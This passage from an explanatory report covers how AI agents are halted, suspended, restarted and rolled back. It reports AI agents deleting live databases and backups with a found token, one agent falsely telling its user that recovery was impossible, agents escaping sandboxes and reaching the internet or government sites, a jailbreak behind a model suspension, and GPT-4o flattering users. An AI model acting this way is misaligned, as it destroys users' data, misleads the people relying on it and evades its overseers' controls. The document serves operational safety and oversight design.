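The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the permission check relies on a cached answer that may be slightly out of date. This is a much smaller version of the cached-token problem. At the refund agent's pace, a 35-second delay would cost about $930. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay and ultimately wants the stop to be immediate.

Control Room also fails closed. If it breaks down, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the system refuses all requests for output from the jobs it covers until it is working again. An attacker therefore gains nothing by disabling it, but an ordinary breakdown can halt much of the company's research. This tradeoff is sensible for research, where a delay seldom endangers anyone, but it would be a poor one for a hospital that relied on a model to monitor patients.

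The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop, so they exclude the time taken to detect a problem and decide what to do, which can be far longer. The count ends when the model's output stops. If an agent has already started a program that copies files, the program can finish without further output from the model, so OpenAI needs other safeguards to contain it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes combining monitoring with sandboxes, the sealed environments in which research models run. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), training takes place without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

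The 35-second figure applies to research, not to the products that customers use. 凤凰网 reports that by November 10 Control Room covered all of OpenAI's research jobs on frontier models, and that the company was extending it to other research. OpenAI says its external services run on a more centralised system that already has its own way to take a model down. A retailer whose agent uses an OpenAI model still needs its own way to stop the agent, and should not assume that OpenAI will halt it within 35 seconds.

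Few laws require anything as specific. Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements on stopping a system. None of the 40 fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may start again. Governments have some powers over the model itself. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, reports that the EU has been able to order a model's withdrawal from its market since August 2026. A withdrawal order requires a provider to stop supplying the model, but somebody still has to find and end the agents already running on it.

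Perez proposes that the law require a working means of stopping an agentic system at every point where a stop is possible, along with emergency powers to order a stop at the infrastructure level, such as cloud computing. The first proposal fits the way agents work, since in a purchase, for example, the retailer, the model's provider and the payment provider can each stop something that the others can't. But it would be expensive, and a small company might reasonably object to maintaining several stops for an agent that only sorts email. The risk with the emergency power is that a cloud provider ordered to shut down a runaway agent may be unable to separate it from hospital records on the same machines. The provider would then have to either disobey the order or cause a second emergency.

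## Suspending a service and restarting it

Unlike a halt, a suspension has to leave the activity in a condition to start again. The operator brings the work in progress to a consistent point, saves the system's state, queues or refuses new requests, and brings in a substitute. In a well-planned suspension, the operator arranges the substitute in advance so that, for example, a hospital can keep working if it loses access to its records because a cloud provider shut down somebody else's agent.

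### Stopping where the work can resume

The refund agent handles each valid claim in four steps: it decides on the claim, instructs the payment provider, enters the payment in the accounts and writes to the customer. The work is at a consistent point when the provider's records and the retailer's accounts agree. They agree before the agent instructs the provider and after it enters the payment, but may differ in between.

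Suppose a supervisor suspends the agent while ten refunds are in progress. In four cases, the agent has not yet instructed the provider, so those requests go back into the queue. In three, the provider has confirmed the payment but the accounts don't show it, so somebody has to add the entries. In the last three, the agent has sent the instruction but received no reply. The money may or may not have gone, and resending the instruction could pay the customer twice. The retailer has to ask the provider about each of these refunds and treat it as unresolved until the provider replies.

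If the retailer still trusts the agent, it can let the agent finish all ten refunds, which takes about 30 seconds. If the retailer suspects the agent caused the trouble, a separate program should sort the refunds using the provider's records.

The saved state should let someone who was not there resume the work. For each waiting request, it should record the arrival time, the last completed step and any reference number from the provider. It should also include the versions of the model and its instructions, any scheduled tasks, and the reason for the suspension. The agent's payment credentials should stay out of the file, since anyone who obtained the file could use them.

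The agent's working memory needs more care, because reloading it at the restart could bring back the fault. The retailer should keep the old memory as evidence and start new sessions from the queue.

Whether to queue new requests or refuse them depends on how long they stay useful. A refund request is still worth handling the next day. Approving a card payment at a shop till is no use an hour later, so a bank that suspends its fraud filter needs a substitute immediately. Customers whose requests are queued also need confirmation that the company has received them, or many will send them again.

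### Substitutes and the backlog

Replacing the refund agent completely would take 60 people. If the fixed rule for small claims, described earlier, can settle 12 of the 20 requests that arrive each minute, staff would handle the other eight, which would take 24 people at three minutes per request.

Suppose the retailer has only nine people available, who together can handle three requests a minute. The backlog then grows by five requests a minute. After a six-hour suspension, 1,800 customers are waiting, and their requests will take 90 hours of staff time.

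When the agent returns, the time it needs to clear the backlog is

time to clear = backlog ÷ (handling rate − arrival rate)

If 20 requests arrive each minute, an agent that can handle only 20 a minute never catches up. An agent that can handle 25 a minute reduces the backlog by five a minute and clears it in six hours. If the nine staff also keep working, the backlog falls by eight a minute and is cleared in three hours and 45 minutes. The retailer therefore needs some spare capacity before it can suspend the agent for long.

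To work manually, staff also need accounts that can issue payments without the agent, a screen that shows the orders, and an up-to-date copy of the refund policy. A company may have let these lapse. The retailer could keep them all in use by sending staff one request a minute on ordinary days, which would occupy three people.

Another model can serve as the substitute. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the programmer Willison (2026) was running a script that called the model about once a minute. One call succeeded, and the next returned an error message with an instruction to switch to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. A person can follow that instruction, but a program fails unless its developer has built in the switch. A retailer whose agent relied on Fable 5 would have needed to test Opus 4.8 on refund requests beforehand.

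Opus 4.8 was available because the government's order covered only two of Anthropic's models. If the order had covered the whole company, the model and its substitute would both have become unavailable. A substitute from another provider avoids that problem, as does the fixed rule, which doesn't use a model.

### Approving a restart

The machinery standard ISO 13850 separates resetting an emergency stop from restarting the machine, and the same separation is useful for software. An engineer can confirm the repair, but somebody else should decide whether the agent may make payments again. At the retailer, the manager who accepted the risk of a $4,800 loss would be a sensible person to decide, since the engineer may be too confident in the repair and the supervisor is under pressure from a growing queue. Because the repair changes the agent, the restart will often need a new risk assessment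 under clause 8.2 of ISO/IEC 42001.

That manager should first ask for evidence that the repaired agent can handle the requests it got wrong. Staff can rerun those requests with payment switched off and check the agent's answers. OpenAI did something similar after it paused internal access to a long-running model in 2026, using the failures it had seen to build new evaluations. Passing this test shows that the repair works on known cases, but it provides little evidence about other faults, including any the repair introduced.

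The next step is to let the agent handle a few live requests. Suppose it takes one a minute, and three staff check each decision before the payment goes out. If it makes n decisions without an error, the retailer can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below q, where

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, q is roughly 3/n. After 300 correct decisions, which take five hours, the retailer can rule out an error rate above about 1%. At full speed, an agent that wrongly paid 1% of requests would still cost the retailer $960 an hour. Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% would take 3,000 decisions, or 50 hours at this pace. The retailer would probably speed the agent up in stages instead, perhaps to five decisions a minute and then 20, and keep its cap on suspect refunds. The calculation also assumes that the sample resembles normal trade. The sample could easily miss a fault that affects only orders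 in a foreign currency.

Restarting in stages also lets a company choose what resumes first. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then examined each workload before letting it resume. Safety and alignment research moved to new, more secure environments first. In mid-August, the largest planned training run was still on hold while OpenAI used smaller ones to test the safeguards.

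### Stale permissions and data

An agent that resumes where it left off after a suspension may act on facts that are no longer true. Suppose staff work from a copy of the refund queue during the six-hour suspension and handle 1,080 requests, but the agent's original queue still lists those requests as waiting. If staff approved them all, the agent could pay every one a second time, at a cost of $86,400.

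The agent should therefore look up each order again immediately before paying. The retailer can also give every claim a unique number and ask the payment provider to refuse a second payment with the same number. But providers may keep these numbers for only a limited time, so this protection can expire during a long suspension.

Permissions can also go out of date. An expired credential is only an inconvenience, because the agent's payment fails and somebody notices. A bigger problem is a credential that still works after the authority behind it has gone. For example, a manager may have lowered the agent's payment limit from $500 to $200 during the suspension, while the saved session still allows $500. The retailer can avoid this by issuing new credentials at the restart, based on current permissions. It should also ask again for any approval that a person gave before the suspension.

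If the agent was due to send reminders or release held payments during those six hours, it may try to do everything in the first minute after it restarts. Someone should review the overdue tasks before the restart and cancel any that no longer make sense.

### Four suspensions in 2026

AI companies suspended parts of their work several times in 2026, and four cases differ in useful ways.

| Suspension | What stopped | What it left running | Condition for returning |
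|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 to July 1 | Both models, for every customer | Anthropic's other models | The US government's approval |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September 20 to October 1 | Training, evaluation and use with tools | Less capable models, and use without tools | A verified repair and further attack tests |
| Anthropic's internal evaluations, from October | Live internet access | Evaluations that don't need it | Unclear |
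| Waymo's driverless freeway rides, from November | Freeway rides across the US | Rides on city streets | In California, the state has to lift its bar |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from accessing either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived by letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards.

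Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the withdrawal could not be partial because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Even so, Willison did not lose access until 9:59 pm, more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

Anthropic's first statement gave no conditions for restoring the service. The company could hardly have set any, because the decision belonged to the government and a company cannot easily show that it has repaired an unspecified fault. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report behind the order, in which Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and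 new safeguards.

The government let Mythos 5 return to some US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 came back the next day on Anthropic's own services and was due to follow on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. An early return was probably easier to approve for Mythos 5, which had only a small number of known users, than for Fable 5, which had gone out to hundreds of millions of people.

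Perez calls this a structured reopening, conditioned on evidence. But in Anthropic's tests, much weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. By the company's account, then, the repair blocked something that was never especially dangerous. The repair also made the service worse, because the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and sends them to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) therefore warned businesses not to expect a simple return to normal after the 19-day suspension.

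OpenAI's suspension began on September 20, when an agent that was supposed to use a stored copy of the web reached a public chatbot service through the gap in DNS filtering described earlier. OpenAI stopped the training run and later extended the pause to all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision to halt development came within hours of a separate disclosure on September 25 about agents' unexpected behaviour on government websites. The wider pause therefore seems to have come a few days after the first.

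While the pause was still in force, OpenAI published two conditions for resuming. In a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company said it would first verify that it had closed the gap, and would also do more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It admitted that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. An assumption that has just proved false is a good place to begin a restart review, because other safeguards may rest on it.

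The second condition proved valuable. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes red-teaming agents that escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated. If the service had restarted as soon as the original gap was closed, these weaknesses might all have been missed.

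The conditions still left a lot to OpenAI's judgement, including how much red-teaming would be enough and who outside the company would assess the results. On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reviewers could check this documentation, although the company describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

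OpenAI ended the pause on October 1, according to its November account of its safeguards. It announced the restart on October 23, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Outsiders could not compare the evidence with the conditions until about three weeks after training had resumed.

Anthropic's October suspension was narrower, covering only live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. A stored copy of the web can replace live access, but it works as a safeguard only if the network around it is closed. OpenAI's agent was using a stored copy when it got out.

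On November 11, a California regulator barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, while its cars kept running on city streets. The company said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Extending the pause beyond California was reasonable, since a car that misreads a closure in one state may well do so in another.

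Three of these suspensions could be partial because the company already knew which model each job used, whether it had internet access, or what kind of road each trip would take. Anthropic lacked the equivalent information about its users. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to evaluate whether they need internal controls for establishing users' nationalities. Collecting that information from hundreds of millions of people would be intrusive, and the company might never need it. The retailer, however, can easily label each refund with its amount, product, country and model version, and later suspend any one of those groups separately.

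### What a suspension costs

Much of the harm from suspending a service falls on its users. Anthropic apologised to its customers in June, but this did not help businesses whose software depended on Fable 5. Organisations using Mythos 5 to find and repair security flaws also lost it for at least two weeks, while attackers could still use other tools. At OpenAI, the burden fell mostly on the company itself. OpenAI said the security work that followed the Hugging Face incident had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

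A suspension can increase the danger it is supposed to reduce. Fortune reports that in Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If the advantage is similar on freeways, passengers who switch to human-driven cars during the pause face a higher risk of injury. The pause may still be right, because a car that drives into a construction closure could kill several workers at once. But whoever decides should compare the risk of the service with the risk of what people will use instead.

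Nine staff work throughout the refund agent's six-hour suspension and for another three hours and 45 minutes to help clear the backlog. At $25 an hour, they cost about $2,200. The agent would have paid out $576,000 in those six hours. By this rough calculation, if the fault makes more than about one payment in 260 wrong, suspending the agent costs less than leaving it on while engineers look for the cause.

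That figure leaves out the cost to customers. If the delay costs each of the 1,800 people in the backlog $2, the total rises to $5,800 and the break-even point to about one payment in 100. Some would lose far more, for example because they need the money for rent. The retailer can reduce that harm by letting customers mark claims as urgent and having staff handle the urgent ones first. If the fault affects only one type of product, the retailer can hold refunds for that type only.

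## Reversing what a system has done

Suspending the refund agent prevents new mistakes but leaves its earlier ones in place. If an engineer then proposes a "rollback", colleagues may take it to mean restoring an earlier model, restoring data, or undoing effects in the outside world, but only the last of these counts as reversal.

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, makes a similar distinction. An operator can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but can only partly restore the world. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Mechanisms for undoing external effects, such as payments, were even rarer.

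### Restoring an earlier model

To restore last week's refund agent, the retailer must have kept everything that determined its behaviour, including the model, its instructions, its tool settings and the surrounding software. If a supplier runs the model, the supplier must still offer the old version. The guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 suggests documenting a rollback plan, but the plan will fail if the old version can't read records that the new one has written. A rollback can also do harm. When Knight Capital rolled back its software, it spread a fault to servers that had been working.

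A staged release leaves less to undo. The retailer could send 5% of requests, which is one a minute, to the new version while the old version handles the rest. If the new version gets every refund wrong, the retailer loses $80 a minute instead of $1,600, and engineers can stop the loss by sending all requests to the old version. A staged release only helps if someone is measuring whatever has gone wrong.

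In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline:

- **April 24–25 (Thursday and Friday):** OpenAI released the update in stages over two days.
- **April 27 (Sunday):** After two days of monitoring, the company concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the harm.
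- **April 28 (Monday):** OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because it had to keep the service stable.

The first users to receive the update may therefore have had it for about five days. Changing the instructions was much quicker than replacing the model, but it only mitigated the problem.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI now says it was wrong to go ahead despite their doubts. Its early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, including one that rewarded the model for responses users had marked with a thumbs-up. A trial that measures whether users like a model is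 poorly suited to catching flattery, since many people enjoy it.

The rollback changed only later conversations. If a user had quit a job on the model's advice that weekend, the rollback would not have restored it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

An agent's long-term memory may need to be restored too. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot of an agent's whole memory each time something is added, so that a user can ask in ordinary language to go back to an earlier one. The system does not try to undo effects on outside services, so an agent whose memory no longer includes a payment may make that payment again. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) mentions a tool called ACRFence that addresses this risk by recording irreversible effects and restricting what a restored agent can retry.

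### Restoring data

Point-in-time recovery returns a database to an earlier moment. It requires a snapshot, which is a complete copy of the database, and a log that lists every later change in order. To restore its accounts to 2:59 pm, the retailer loads the midnight snapshot and replays the log up to 2:59 pm. With the snapshot alone, the retailer would lose almost 15 hours of entries.

Replit, a platform on which people build apps with an AI agent, offers both methods. According to Replit's documentation, owners can restore a live database to any second in the past seven days by default, and some plans extend this to 28 days. Owners have to restore an app's code and its live database separately, because restoring one does not change the other.

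Replit improved its recovery tools after its agent deleted a live database in July 2025 during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing the agent at the time. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to live data because the team had not realised that the development and live versions of the app shared one database.

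The agent then gave Lemkin wrong information about recovery. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that a rollback was impossible and every version of the database was gone, according to the agent. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. If he had trusted the agent, he might have given up on data that was still there. As with an agent's claims of success, the company should check such a statement directly, by asking the platform's staff or looking in the platform's recovery tools.

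Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Replit also began work on a planning mode in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking their code.

A similar accident in April 2026 also affected the backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, and its volume-level backups with a single call to PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. The deletion caused a 30-hour outage. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine. Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account.

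A backup offers little protection against an agent whose credentials can delete it. When an AI agent deleted a Railway customer's database, the deletion also made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The company also keeps offsite copies in case of disaster.

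Restoring a snapshot can do damage even when it succeeds, because it erases the good changes made since the snapshot along with the bad ones. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with files that an agent had edited and somebody else had then edited. Restoring the original file erased the later work in all eight cases. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current file, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both were on the same line, it left the file for a person to sort out. The tests were small, and none involved two people writing at the same time.

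Restoring the retailer's accounts to the moment before the faulty update would make matters worse. The wrong refunds would disappear from the books while customers kept the money, and valid refunds paid since then would disappear too. The agent might then pay those claims again. It is safer to restore the old accounts as a separate copy, compare them with the current ones, and add correcting entries.

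### Sagas and compensating actions

Reversing a payment that has left the company requires a compensating action. The standard way to organise such actions comes from *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987). To stop long database transactions from holding up short ones, the paper proposed dividing a long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, called a saga, and letting other work run in between. If the sequence fails partway through, the system runs compensating transactions to repair what it has already done.

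Each step T has its own compensating step C. If the first j steps succeed and the next one fails, the full sequence is

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

The refund agent's four steps could form a saga.

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve the claim and mark it as settled | Reopen the claim |
| 2 | Instruct the provider to pay | Cancel the payment or, if it has gone through, reclaim it |
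| 3 | Enter the payment in the accounts | Add an opposite entry |
| 4 | Write to the customer | Send a correction |

Suppose step 3 fails because the accounts show the customer has already been refunded for the order. The system cancels the payment and then reopens the claim. If it reopened the claim first, another copy of the agent could pick it up and pay again before the original payment was cancelled.

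The program that runs the saga has to log each step so that after a crash it can identify which steps to compensate. The compensating steps must also be safe to repeat, because the program might crash after cancelling a payment but before logging the cancellation. Cancelling payment 4471 twice is harmless, but adding $80 to an account twice leaves the balance $80 too high.

Garcia-Molina and Salem promise only that compensating transactions will "amend a partial execution". This is more accurate than the guarantee described in DevPath's teaching text *Long-Lived Transactions and Sagas*, that either all of the steps succeed or none do. Each step takes effect as soon as it finishes, so a customer can spend the $80 before the system tries to reclaim it. Compensation can also fail. If the provider's service is down, the program can try again later, but if the customer has closed the account,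 a person has to take over. Some steps, such as sending a letter that the customer then reads, have no real compensation. Designers therefore try to put these steps after every step that might fail.

A saga also runs its compensating steps only when a step fails. Every step of the faulty agent's refunds succeeded, so nothing would have triggered compensation. The retailer could still use the compensating steps, but it would first have to work out which refunds were wrong.

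### Which actions can be undone

An action is reversible if the company can restore the earlier state exactly, compensable if a further action can make up for it at a known and limited cost, and irreversible if neither is possible. According to Waghmare and Sufi, exact restoration is possible only if the company has a full record of the earlier state and the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and if no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

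Their own scale adds two levels, one for actions that change nothing and one for actions that are hard to recover from because recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. They used the scale, with AI assistance, to produce draft ratings for 536 tools that agents can use. They rated 333 as changing nothing, 31 as restorable, 18 as compensable, 39 as hard to recover from and 115 as irreversible. Sufi reviewed 148 of these ratings, also with AI assistance. He agreed with 75 and judged 67 of the tools to be harder to undo, so the draft may understate the difficulty.

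The same action can belong to different classes in different circumstances. In one test, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Companies can therefore make an action easier to undo by adding safeguards.

| Action | Usual class | Safeguard | Class with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a database that has no separate backup | Irreversible | Wait 48 hours before erasing anything | Reversible for 48 hours |
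| Overwrite a customer's record | Irreversible if no copy exists | Save the old record first | Reversible until somebody acts on the new one |
| Pay a refund | Compensable, with some losses | Hold the payment for 24 hours | Reversible for 24 hours |
| Email a customer | Irreversible | Have a person approve the draft | The draft is reversible, but the sent email is not |

Railway already had a 48-hour delay for customers who deleted data through its website, but not for deletions through its API, which the PocketOS agent used. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since extended the delay to the API.

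Unlike a delay, prior approval splits an action into a proposal, which anyone can discard without having to undo anything, and the action itself, which is as hard to undo as it would be without approval. Its value therefore depends on how well the approver checks the proposal.

The 18-minute fault described earlier produced 360 wrong refunds, worth $28,800. Suppose 240 are still pending when the agent stops. The retailer cancels those and keeps $19,200. The other 120 have reached customers. The retailer asks for the money back and recovers 84 refunds, worth $6,720. It loses the other 36, worth $2,880. If staff spend 15 minutes on each of the 120 cases, the work would take 30 hours and cost $750 at $25 an hour.

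With a 24-hour hold on payments, all 360 refunds would still have been pending, and the retailer could have cancelled them. It would need to hold the letters too, or customers would hear about refunds that never arrived. But the hold would make every honest customer wait an extra day, and about $2.3 million in refunds would be pending at any moment.

A hold also works only if the company finds the fault in time. If every refund is wrong, the number that get out is

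wrong refunds paid = rate × (time until the agent stops − length of the hold)

or zero if the hold is longer. If the fault ran for 30 hours, a 24-hour hold would let through six hours of refunds, or 7,200 payments worth $576,000.

The retailer could instead hold only refunds with no matching return, which number about 576 a day in normal trade. If the wrong refunds were all for goods that customers had kept, this hold would have caught all 360. It would mostly delay refunds to customers whose parcels had been lost, so staff could check those claims first.

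### Research on undo for AI agents

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presented an early design for agents. At the time, people usually checked an agent's proposed action before it ran. Patil and colleagues argued that checking the result afterwards is often easier, provided that the system can undo the action or limit the damage.

When an agent calls an outside service, GoEX looks for the reverse action in a table. If there is none, it has a language model write one and records whether it works. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that this gives no guarantee. They describe their approach as letting the model be wrong at most once, but even one mistake is too many when the action is deleting a database. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions in it.

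For databases, GoEX offers two kinds of undo. Versioning keeps a change provisional until the user accepts it, which makes the undo reliable but can keep other users waiting. Reversal makes the change immediately and relies on a reverse operation written by the model, which GoEX first tests on a small imitation of the database. For actions with no undo, such as sending email, GoEX limits what the agent can access. The paper presents a design and does not measure how often the undo succeeds.

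Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, did measure the benefit of undo. STRATUS is a group of AI agents that repair faults in cloud services. Before each attempted repair, it records the state of the system and scores the severity of the problem:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights, w, are positive. A repair agent then runs up to 20 commands. If the severity is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise, an undo agent goes through a list of the commands, latest first, and restores what each one changed. In one example, a repair that installs faulty software raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo returns it to 15.

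Using GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems in the AIOpsLab benchmark when it could undo failed attempts and retry. It solved three when it could retry but not undo, and two when it could make only one attempt. This suggests that retrying helps little if each attempt starts from the damage left by the last, although 13 problems is a small sample. Undoing and retrying took an average of 812 seconds per problem, compared with 73 for a single attempt.

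On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems. It was helped by eight problems in which the fault disappeared when the agent restarted the affected component, which Chen and colleagues warn may not happen in reality.

They also prove that, between repair attempts, the severity never exceeds its starting level. The proof assumes that every undo is exact and that only one agent changes the system at a time. To meet the first assumption, STRATUS refuses actions that it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. This method suits cloud platforms, which already keep a description of their intended state. It would do little for the retailer, because a wrong refund sets off no alert and breaks no machine. The severity would stay the same, so the system would not undo the refund.

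Later projects try to plan recovery in advance. *POLAR* (2026) notes that SagaLLM, which applies the saga pattern to agents, prepares compensating actions when it plans a task. It objects that people can audit a SagaLLM or STRATUS rollback only after it has run. POLAR instead works out a possible reverse sequence before the agent acts, and rejects calls that are not reversible enough. The version its developers evaluated checks proposed actions against the current state but does not simulate the full resulting state, so it could miss some consequences.

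*AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and its working environment together, which avoids a mismatch between the two. It also keeps information from the abandoned attempt, so the agent is less likely to repeat the same mistake.

Waghmare and Sufi tested whether classifying actions by how reversible they are could help decide when an agent should ask for approval. They applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs. In 29 of these, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. Their rules would have paused that action in all 29 runs, while a simpler rule that requires approval before any change would have paused it in 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, the two approaches produced almost the same number of pauses, 1,904 and 1,895. All 11 extra catches came from treating web page visits as a way for private data to leak. Because the runs were recordings, the study cannot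 show whether a person would have refused the action.

There is little evidence about rollback from working businesses. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on reliability, lists rollback among the recommended practices for agents, but finds that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments. It finds only one study of agent applications in production.

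### Redress for decisions about people

When a system has made wrong decisions about people, reversal means finding everyone affected, reopening their cases, correcting the records and paying redress. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how large that task can become. The scheme was automated, but it applied a fixed formula to tax records, not machine learning, to work out whether people on welfare had been overpaid.

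The formula spread a person's annual income evenly across the year. Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose their job and claim benefits. The formula would count A$1,000 of income in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those in which they earned nothing, so it could produce a debt they did not owe.

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them. The summary of the Royal Commission's report describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued the scheme for almost three more years.

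In 2020, the government decided to cancel every debt it had raised wholly or partly through averaging. Some of the people affected probably did owe something, but cancelling all the debts meant that the government didn't have to recalculate each one and people didn't have to find old payslips.

Compensation took longer and was often small. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts it at A$112 million, paid in late 2022 to around 400,000 people, an average of about A$280 each. One in four received less than A$50. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million if the courts approved. RNZ (2025) reports that this would bring the total cost of repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion. Administering the new payments would cost about A$60 million, according to The Independent. The government had designed Robodebt as part of a package to save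 A$1.5 billion over five years.

Some of the harm could not be remedied. RNZ reports that the royal commission found the scheme had pushed vulnerable people further into debt and caused multiple suicides.

Finding the people affected could be harder with a machine-learning system. Averaging was a known step that a debt calculation either used or did not, but a model's errors may be scattered among thousands of sound decisions. Running a repaired model on the old cases would identify some errors but miss any that it repeats.

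If the refund agent had wrongly refused claims, the retailer could not rely on complaints to find the affected customers, because some would have given up. It would need a record of each decision, including the model version and the information the agent had at the time. Suppose the faulty version refused 1,000 claims, of which 600 were valid. Paying all 1,000, much as Australia cancelled all the averaged debts, would cost $32,000 in invalid refunds. Staff could instead review every claim in 50 hours, at three minutes each, for $1,250. The retailer should therefore reopen each case itself and contact the customers it owes.

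## Who may intervene, and how well people do it

Stop authority is the recognised power of a person or role to halt, suspend or override a system. If a company has not decided who holds it, a fault can continue while staff with a working stop control wonder whether they may use it.

Perez divides the subject into four questions: what people can stop, who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. The last two are easy to confuse. The retailer might set its evidence threshold at 100 suspect refunds, but it also has to decide whether to act on a warehouse worker's report that parcels are not coming back or wait for an engineer to agree. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models in June 2026, the company had the technical means to comply, and the dispute was over the other three questions.

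For the refund agent, the retailer might answer all four as follows.

| Role | What they may stop | Evidence they need | Power to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Nothing directly, but a report goes to the supervisor | A payment or refusal that looks wrong | None |
| Any employee | New payments by the agent | An honest belief that something is wrong | None |
| Automatic monitor | New payments by the agent | A breached limit or a cluster of alarms | None |
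| Shift supervisor | The agent, its sub-agents and its queue | Their own judgement or somebody's report | Only if a check finds no fault |
| Engineer on call | All of the above, plus the agent's credentials and network access | Signs that an earlier stop has not fully worked | None |
| Manager who accepted the risk | Anything the retailer controls | Their own judgement or a colleague's advice | Yes, after seeing test results |
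| Payment provider | All refunds from the retailer's account | A verified request, or its own fraud checks | On the manager's verified request |

### Many may stop, few may restart

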